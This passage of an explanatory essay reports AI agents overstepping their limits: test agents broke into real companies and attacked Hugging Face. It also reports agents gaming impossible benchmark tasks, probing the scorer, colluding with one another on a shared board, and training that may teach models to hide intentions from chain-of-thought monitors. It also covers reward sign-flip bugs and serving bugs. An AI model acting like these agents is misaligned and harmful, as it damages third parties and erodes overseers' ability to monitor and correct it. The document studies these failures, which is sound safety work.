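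Labellers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. Explicit text therefore got some of the lowest scores, which the bug turned into the highest. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest a remedy like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. A labeller who saw a stream of explicit text could then have halted the run. This works only if people see the model's output during training, as they did in some of the team's experiments, where labellers kept judging new samples and the researchers periodically retrained the reward model on their answers. With the sign reversed, those answers would have made things worse, because the more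 labellers rejected explicit text, the lower its score would have fallen and the higher its reward would have risen.

Sign errors are easy to make and to overlook. The paper's own formula for training the reward model seems to lack a minus sign. Training with the formula as written would teach the reward model to give the labellers' favourite text the lowest score. The experiments worked, so the error was presumably only in the printed formula.

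### Reward code with access to a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. Developers search the CoT for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive, and they generally try to keep it from influencing the reward.

Suppose a model in training writes that it will fake the results of a coding test, and then does so. A grader that reads the sentence may give a low score. The model can then raise its score equally by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. If it only stops mentioning it, the cheating continues and the developers lose their warning.

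Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) discloses an error that created this incentive. The report covers Claude Mythos Preview, which was then the company's most capable model and available only to selected customers. In about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task), the error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought. The affected tasks were office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of STEM problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

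Giving reward code access to the chain of thought does no harm if the code doesn't use it. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total would give the same reward whatever the model had written in its chain of thought. But Anthropic acknowledges that in some cases the chain of thought reached preference models, which judge responses much as OpenAI's reward model did. A preference model could easily give a response a lower score because the chain of thought stated a plan to cheat. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

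Two months earlier, Anthropic had stated in a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look a particular way. The April document repeats the sentence almost word for word but adds "generally". The earlier statement was wrong for part of Opus 4.6's training, presumably because Anthropic had not yet found the larger error.

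*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also describes a separate, smaller fault that exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after finding this fault to prevent similar ones. It also points to an earlier model, Opus 4, whose reasoning seems to have been exposed because the company was unclear about whether avoiding this was a priority.

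Anthropic had a process for checking training tasks in advance for flaws that would let a model earn reward without doing the task properly, and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. The process found many problems but missed others, and Anthropic has not measured how well it works. The company accepts that its errors reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

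### Why the error matters if behaviour looks normal

The damage from exposed reasoning is mainly to the evidence. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful goal. If it does, they expect its reasoning to reveal something suspicious in 90% of audits. If it doesn't, they expect a false alarm in 5%. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance of a harmful goal is:

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%

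Now suppose training has taught the model to leave such things out, so that an audit would catch a harmful goal only 30% of the time. The same clean result would then leave about a 7.6% chance that the model has a harmful goal, but developers who don't know about the error would still calculate 1.2%. These numbers are invented, but real developers who didn't know about such an error would also underestimate the risk.

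There is only weak evidence of how the training error affected Mythos Preview. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for previous models. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what its reasoning reveals. The training error could have contributed, but the model's much greater overall capability could explain the rise just as well.

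More reassuringly, the model did just as well on mathematics problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it probably wasn't hiding useful information in the exact wording. But this test would not detect a model that simply left an unflattering intention out of its reasoning. Since the error was confined to three areas, it would help to compare how openly the model reasons on tasks in those areas and on other tasks.

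Anthropic's safety case does not depend heavily on the chain of thought. The company has little confidence that any leading model reports its reasoning completely and accurately, and Redwood Research agrees that keeping the reasoning informative was not one of Anthropic's top priorities. Redwood doesn't think these accidents are the main reason Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. It suspects more ordinary causes. For example, Claude sometimes thinks in its final answer, which training does reward, and the habits it learns there may carry over to its reasoning.

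These effects can also pass from one model to the next. Early in training, Anthropic teaches new models to imitate transcripts from older ones. If a model learned to leave something out because of a bug, newer models could learn the same omission from its transcripts, even after engineers have fixed the bug.

### A similar error at OpenAI

OpenAI accidentally gave some graders the chain of thought during training, although Redwood Research, in criticizing Anthropic for the same mistake, had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding it. OpenAI discovered the error after it built a system to detect such errors automatically and scanned its past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* gives the affected share as 1.5% of training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

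OpenAI concluded that the effect was probably small. Access to the reasoning did not measurably change the graders' scores, and monitors' measured ability to detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that ability. This is better evidence than Anthropic has published about its own error.

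Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI but pointed out that a rare effect could escape both tests. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only then. These cases would make up 0.0015% of all attempts:

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

That is far too few to change the average scores, but the training runs are so large that it could still be enough to teach the model not to mention such a desire. Redwood estimated that there was perhaps a 3% chance that the error had suppressed signs of harmful goals or of something similarly worrying. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the 0.1% scenario was unlikely but that they could not share their reasons.

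### What simple audits might have caught

A simple test before training would have caught the 2019 bug. An engineer could have run the complete reward formula on two fluent passages, one cheerful and one offensive, and checked whether the cheerful one scored higher. Testing the reward model alone would have missed the bug, because the reward model worked correctly and the mistake was in how the training code used its score.

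For the larger Anthropic error, Redwood Research suggests taking 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives and reading them. If 8% of episodes are affected, an inspector would expect to find about eight. The chance of finding none is:

(1 − 0.08)^100 ≈ 0.02%

This assumes the inspector knows that the chain of thought shouldn't be there. Redwood thinks miscommunication may have contributed to the problem. A representative sample is also harder to draw before a company has trained any model on the tasks, although an audit after Opus 4.6 could still have protected Mythos Preview.

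The same audit would almost certainly have missed the smaller error, which affected 0.01% of episodes. A sample of 100 episodes has about a 1% chance of including an affected one, and an inspector would need to sample around 30,000 for a 95% chance. That error was concentrated near the end of training, so Redwood suggests giving such influential stages extra attention.

An automated test could cover far more episodes. Redwood proposes changing only the chain of thought in a recorded attempt and recalculating the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the code must be using the reasoning. This test could miss a grader that reacts to the reasoning only rarely. Engineers could instead put a unique marker in the chain of thought and search for it in the grader's input. Finding it would show that the grader had access to the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning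 affected the score.

Redwood estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable check would have taken one person a couple of weeks. These estimates are rough, since Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation. But even ten times as much work would be small for a company training models of this size.

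### Could a bug reverse a powerful system's goal?

Some people who worry about advanced AI see the 2019 bug as a small version of a much worse accident. They imagine developers giving a very powerful system a detailed and accurate description of what people value as its objective. A single wrong character in the code could reverse the sign of that objective, so that the system pursued what people most want to avoid. A system indifferent to people might kill everyone, but this one might cause something worse, such as suffering on a vast scale.

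Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, calls an outcome worse than extinction "hyperexistential". He proposes a safeguard called hyperexistential separation, which means designing a system so that it is far from any such outcome and no single reversal could cause one. Giving the system a narrow goal might achieve this. If a system built only to manufacture a medicine had its goal reversed, it would try to prevent the medicine from being made. That could be very harmful, but the system would have no detailed description of human values to reverse.

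The 2019 case also shows a difficulty with this idea. The reversed model produced explicit text because the instructions had singled it out as especially bad. If they had not mentioned it, the bug would probably have produced gloomy stories, but correct training would then have done less to discourage explicit text. Developers could leave the prohibition out of the reward and enforce it with a separate filter, so that a mistake in one place would not be enough to let explicit text through. The reward and the filter would have to be separate enough that one bug could not affect both, since a single bug at OpenAI flipped two signs.

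Critics of the argument reply that most serious bugs produce a system that doesn't work. A reversed goal is dangerous only if almost everything else is right, including the description of human values and the system's ability to act on it. They also think developers would notice such an obvious error. A system that learns from scratch would start behaving badly while it was still too weak to hide this, since learning to deceive takes time, and its developers would turn it off.

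Defenders of the argument answer that careful organisations often miss obvious mistakes, and that expensive training runs continue while people sleep. A reversal of the training goal could also occur late, when the system is capable enough to recognise a test and behave well until it is over. For example, an engineer might change the meaning of a database setting and forget to update a program that relies on it. After release, such an error could reverse the goal only of a system that was still learning, and most models in service today have fixed weights.

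The OpenAI case suggests that a serious bug can leave a system's abilities intact. GPT-2 could write fluently before the faulty stage of training began, and the drift penalty preserved that ability. Developers still usually apply reinforcement learning to models that are already capable, so a reversed reward only has to redirect skills the model already has. The critics' assumption of a weak system learning from scratch therefore fits current methods poorly.

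The critics are right that this reversal was easy to see, since anyone who had read a few samples during the run would have known that something was wrong. The incident is also weak evidence about a catastrophe. OpenAI called the output "maximally bad", but only by the standard of a reward model that scored the tone of a few lines of fiction. Nobody has built a system with an accurate description of human values that a bug could reverse.

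The error that exposed models' reasoning at Anthropic went unnoticed through the training of several models, despite the company's checks, because training continued normally and nothing in the models' output revealed it. But this error did not reverse a goal, and there is no evidence that it gave any model a harmful one. The two cases suggest that a complete reversal is likely to be found quickly if anyone looks, while an error that mainly hides evidence can last much longer. Both kinds of error together would be worse than either alone, because a model with a partly wrong goal might misbehave only rarely, and its reasoning would no longer help developers find out why.

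A bug that swapped the "better" and "worse" labels in one dataset could plausibly change a reward model's preferences in other domains too. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain, and its preferences also reversed in seven others. The cause in that case was bad data rather than a bug. Developers should be able to detect such a broad reversal easily with a few test questions, provided they test the reward model before they train anything with it.

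## Faults in running and testing AI models

After releasing a model, developers keep changing the software that runs it, and a mistake in those changes can make a sound model give bad answers. Mistakes in setting up a test can do more harm if the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools and take many steps on its own. In 2026, agents from several developers broke into real companies' computers during tests.

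### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate bugs.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. Engineers had set these servers up for inputs of up to a million tokens (the words, parts of words and symbols that a language model processes). Ordinary requests sent there got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, and many more went to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic installed a fix between 4 and 18 September.

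About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one request misrouted in this period. A low error rate can affect that many people because each person sends many requests. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 requests would have had about a 30% chance of at least one error if the errors were independent. They were not independent, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a long series of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

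The second bug was a wrong setting that engineers installed on 25 August on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. They also added a test for unexpected characters.

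The third bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes removed the best token from the choices.

### How a model picks its next token

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The serving software then picks one at random, with more likely tokens chosen more often. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's software picks only from the most likely tokens, adding them in order from the most likely down until their probabilities total a threshold such as 0.99.

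Suppose the text so far is "2 + 2 =". With invented probabilities, the choice might look like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Normal chance of selection | Chance if "4" goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.970 | 97.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.015 | 1.5% | 60% |
| four | 0.010 | 1.0% | 40% |
| All others | 0.005 | 0% | 0% |

The model is equally good in both cases. The last column applies if the software chooses between the two remaining candidates, which makes a very unlikely wrong answer the most likely one.

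Anthropic had first seen a token go missing in December 2024. The temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero, so the software should always have picked the most likely token. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32-bit numbers to save time. As a result, the most likely token could differ between steps.

For example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4005 in 32-bit form, which rounds to about 0.4004 in bfloat16. If one step computes the maximum as 0.4005 and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high, it will drop the most likely token.

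Engineers added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 (the report also gives 25 August), they released a fix for the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler. To save time, the software used an approximate search for the most likely tokens. The search was supposed to be inexact only about the least likely candidates, but the compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results. This happened only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together.

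A repair activated the fault, which had been dormant. The bug was very hard to reproduce because the same request could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could make the bug appear or disappear. Anthropic reversed the repair for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the repair for that model as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact search, which was slightly less efficient.

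### Why the causes took weeks to find

Anthropic began investigating only in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. Its usual tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

Random variation in test scores can also hide a small problem. Suppose a healthy model answers 80% of the questions correctly on a test with 500 questions. The typical random error in that score is:

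√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and every one of them gets a wrong answer, the score falls by only 0.64 points. A test on a correctly configured server would show no drop at all. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

Users complained, but their complaints were confusing because each bug had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change, which had seemed routine.

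These bugs were glitches in the strict sense, since the weights were sound and correcting the software restored normal answers.

### Open connections in Irregular's tests

Developers test how well their models can hack computers so that they know which safeguards to add. In a common exercise called capture-the-flag, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an Israeli firm, runs such tests for several developers.

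Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what happened when some of these tests were not properly isolated. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude's instructions also set no limits on where it could look for the hidden text. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems, affecting three organisations in total.

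Four of those runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same company. Irregular had invented a target whose name matched a real website. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and broke in. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, when an internal research model couldn't reach its simulated target, it searched for other targets online and broke into one company's application.

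The earliest incidents were in April, but nobody noticed any of them until 23 July, when Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had just disclosed a breach of its own. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions either. Casual checks of the test records would probably not have helped, since a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six.

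Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools. This is a fair description of how each attack started. Claude could not have reached the companies without the open connection, and its instructions gave it reason to think everything it found was simulated.

The explanation is weaker for what happened later. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed that the real company was part of the exercise, but the detailed account gives this reasoning for only two of the four runs. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because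 the system's clock showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. It never reconsidered that conclusion.

The research model stopped once it identified its target as real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better behaviour in newer models but accepts that three incidents in different scenarios can't establish one.

Google's case had the same cause. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during one of Irregular's tests. Irregular said that, through human error, its fictional company's name overlapped with a real internet domain, and that some test environments had unintended internet access. Google said that Gemini did no damage and stopped when it determined that the companies were real. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple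 companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information.

Google confirmed the incidents only in September, after a newspaper report. It said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini chose to stop, which gives this claim some support, but it had already entered real systems by then. Google learned of the incidents only when Irregular told it in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, so it seems no check had alerted the company in May.

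Irregular's tests also led to an incident with a Meta model. Meta said that the model had not escaped from a secure testing space or carried out an advanced cyberattack. That statement is consistent with a configuration error, because a model with an open connection doesn't have to escape. The statement includes little about what the model did online.

### OpenAI's agents and impossible test tasks

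ETV Bharat also links OpenAI's breach to Irregular, but OpenAI was running that test on its own infrastructure, with no direct internet connection left open. OpenAI's agents broke out of the test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, and in July 2026 they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

The agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents had been involved.

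The agents were working on *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to take control of the program. Some flaws can only crash the program, which makes those tasks impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable under standard settings, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post by an analyst who had studied the benchmark.

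That estimate implies roughly 270 to 360 impossible tasks, but OpenAI reports only 198 that no model has ever solved. The creators may have been too pessimistic, or some solutions to the other 700 tasks may have relied on a shortcut that the scoring missed.

The faulty tasks played a large part in the attack. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 of these joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

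OpenAI's figures point the same way. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(93% / 198) / (7% / 700) ≈ 47

Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. Agents also tend to work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that working longer in itself made an agent more likely to join the board. The figure of 47 therefore can't be attributed to faulty tasks alone.

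An impossible task was not enough to make an agent join, either. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, spread evenly across the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, and most of those agents never used the board. Some may not have found it, and the agents ran on several different models.

The agents' reasoning also makes it hard to blame the benchmark alone. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but very rarely held back. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The benchmark's standard instructions require the agent to use the flaw it has been given. Unless OpenAI had changed them substantially, the agents could not reasonably have read them as allowing an attack on another company. Claude's instructions,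 by contrast, set no such limits, and it was falsely told it had no internet access.

The agents probably did not need to attack Hugging Face, even to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, and Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers. But the agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to another motive, finding solutions to the tasks.

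Earlier faults had helped to shape this behaviour. During training, OpenAI had unintentionally given its models some tasks that they could not complete in the intended way. In one, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of parts of the system it was not supposed to use, changed the time and received a positive reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack. So broken tasks months earlier caused part of what looks like the agent's own contribution in July, much as a bug in a grader can give a model a lasting habit.

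People also missed chances to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the same benchmark, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline, made some repairs and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

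### When a fault gives an agent room to act

In May, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a way around the problem and tried, unsuccessfully, to break through to the internet, whereas an ordinary program would have reported the missing files and stopped. A few days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents to upload it.

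Many faults in ordinary software are fairly safe because the program stops when they occur (fail-stop behaviour), but an agent trained to persist may keep going. The risk is greatest when one fault blocks the intended route and another leaves a different route open. In five of Anthropic's six runs, Claude turned to real companies after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. The OpenAI agents often couldn't take the intended route because the task was impossible, and the flaw in the supporting software gave them another way to continue.

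It is tempting to ask what percentage of each incident was due to configuration and what percentage to the agent. A simple formula shows why there is no such split:

expected break-ins = number of runs × chance of an open route × chance that the agent uses it

Suppose 1% of 100,000 runs have an open route, and agents use 1% of those routes. The expected number of break-ins is then 10. Cutting either percentage to 0.1%, through better configuration or better agent behaviour, would reduce that number to 1.

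The agent's behaviour also depends on its setup. After the breach, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked infrastructure during the benchmark. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This suggests that how a developer deploys a model can matter as much as its training.

When developers test a model's hacking ability, they deliberately turn off some safeguards to see what it can do, so they have to rely more heavily on the barriers around the test. Those barriers can become inadequate even if nobody changes them. For example, an open connection is fairly harmless when the model is too weak to break into anything, but becomes dangerous with a stronger model. A few uneventful trial runs don't prove that the setup is safe, since the same model can behave differently from one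 run to the next.

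## Erratic failures in the models themselves

An AI agent can fail a task on one run and complete it on the next even if every chip, program and setting works correctly. This variation comes from the way language models produce text, and it matters more as developers give agents longer tasks.

### Why the same request can end differently

Some of the variation is deliberate. Models choose words by random sampling, so two runs of the same request can diverge at any word. An agent then acts on what it has written. If one run starts by reading an error log and another by rewriting the code, they will get different results and may end with very different outcomes.

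Runs can differ even at a temperature of zero, because healthy GPUs can round numbers slightly differently. If the two most likely candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.4002 and 0.4001, a rounding difference can reverse their order. Every later token then depends on the changed one.

Models can also fail because of how a request is worded. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who might ask an agent to "cancel my subscription" or to "end my plan". The requests mean the same thing, but an agent may handle only one of them correctly. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites Romanou and colleagues (2026), who found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can lower a model's accuracy by up to 12%. A particular wording may fail every time, so these failures aren't strictly random,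 but they look erratic to someone who phrases the request a little differently each day.

### How errors build up over a long task

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. Then:

P(success) = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.99% of its steps right.

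In practice, agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so many are not fatal. If the 99% agent repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps stay wrong, and its success rate rises from 37% to 90%. But checking can also introduce mistakes. If the agent also breaks 1% of the steps it had got right, about 1.1% of its steps end up wrong and its success rate is 33%, slightly worse than with no checking.

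*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reviews experiments on self-correction and explains that prompting a model to reconsider can turn correct answers into wrong ones. Whether self-correction helps depends on the model's training and the source of the feedback. A failed software test gives an agent new information that a request to "check your answer" doesn't. Some experiments also use the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which an agent doing real work couldn't do because it wouldn't have those answers.

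Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed for a long task. Models that didn't reason before answering made more errors per step once they had made some. Alibaba's Qwen3 models stayed fairly accurate even at turn 100 when allowed to reason. But Feng and colleagues (2025), whose work Hägele and colleagues cite, found that failed lines of reasoning can also bias the steps that follow and that removing them improves accuracy. Restarting a struggling agent may therefore be better than letting it continue.

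### Success rates on longer tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), compared AI agents' success rates with the time skilled people need for the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, so an agent that could sometimes do a difficult task was often unreliable on much easier ones. The 50% and 80% horizons were doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively, so the ratio between them hardly changed as agents managed longer tasks.

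The ratio varies between models and methods. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that in March 2026, METR put the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then an old model, at about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of less than three.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation for such figures. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, its success rate halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

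P(success) = 2^(−task length / 50% horizon)

This formula puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon at about 1/69 of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would mean about 18 minutes for 80% success and 48 seconds for 99%. The 18-minute estimate is close to METR's figure, but nobody has checked the 48-second estimate because METR has too few tasks to measure very high success rates with confidence.

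Ord later concluded instead that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that horizon curves can't establish this. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are hard, with success halving every 10 minutes, and the rest are easy, with success halving every 100 minutes. The risk is constant in each kind of task, but it appears to fall when the two kinds are averaged together. The average success rate drops by 28% over the first 10 minutes and by only 7% between 100 and 110 minutes, because by then nearly all the successes are on easy tasks.

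Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish between these explanations. Zhao's analysis of five leading models in an older METR dataset is evidence against a constant or falling risk of failure as a task goes on. In a newer dataset, the result depends on the source of the human completion times. The analysis also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer, which METR's data can't confirm. So it isn't yet clear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work.

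### Agents' consistency over repeated runs

An agent with a 50% success rate might always succeed on half of its tasks and always fail the other half, or it might have an even chance on every task. A user can learn which tasks to give the first kind of agent, but can't predict whether the second will succeed on a given task.

METR's agents fail partly at random and partly consistently on particular tasks. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Much of what looks like chance in an average score therefore comes from stable differences between tasks.

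Some real variation between runs remains. Merlet Echavarría (2026), also cited by Zhao, calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. This length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard, runs were independent and Ord's formula held.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although accuracy had risen. They measured whether agents gave consistent results, coped with changes in their surroundings and could tell when they were likely to fail. For a task with success rate p, their score for consistent outcomes is:

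consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A 90% success rate gives 0.64, and a 50% rate gives 0. With few runs, chance agreement raises the score, so an agent with a 50% success rate would score 0.2 on average over five runs.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports five repeated trials of five OpenAI agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The most accurate agent also had the most consistent outcomes. This is partly arithmetic, since an agent that rarely fails has little room to be inconsistent. An agent with an average success rate of 95% can't have a consistency score below 0.81, while one with a rate of 70% could score as low as 0.16. High accuracy on an easy benchmark therefore doesn't show that an agent will be consistent on harder work.

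### Measuring error incoherence

Hägele and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic or its research fellowship, asked how much of a model's error is erratic. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal at all. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It divides error into two parts:

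error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely individual runs scatter around that average. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, while a value close to 1 means almost all of the error comes from differences between runs.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. They used hard science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 real programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) and questions on matters such as whether a model is willing to be shut down. They ran each question or problem at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

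Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across every model and kind of task in the study. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, it switched between two opposite answers in almost every run.

Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, the team split runs of the same question at the median reasoning length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent. However, telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be more a sign of incoherence than a cause of it.

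Averaging several answers also helped, reducing variance in proportion to the number of answers but leaving bias unchanged. An agent can't average its actions this way once it has sent a payment or deleted a file.

### What the incoherence measure can show

The measure has an odd property when a task has only two outcomes. Count success as 1 and failure as 0, and let p be the model's success rate. Then:

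bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a single task scored right or wrong, incoherence equals the success rate. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has an incoherence of 0.9, and one that succeeds 10% of the time has 0.1. Incoherence on such a task therefore doesn't show whether the model's failures resembled each other.

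Hägele and colleagues avoid part of this problem by recording which answer the model chose. One of their measures, the Brier score, uses the squared distance between the model's probabilities for the options and the correct answer. For a question with four options where A is correct, the two methods of scoring give:

| Model's answers | Incoherence, right or wrong only | Incoherence, Brier score |
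|---|---|---|
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B 100% | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D one third each | 0 | 0.33 |

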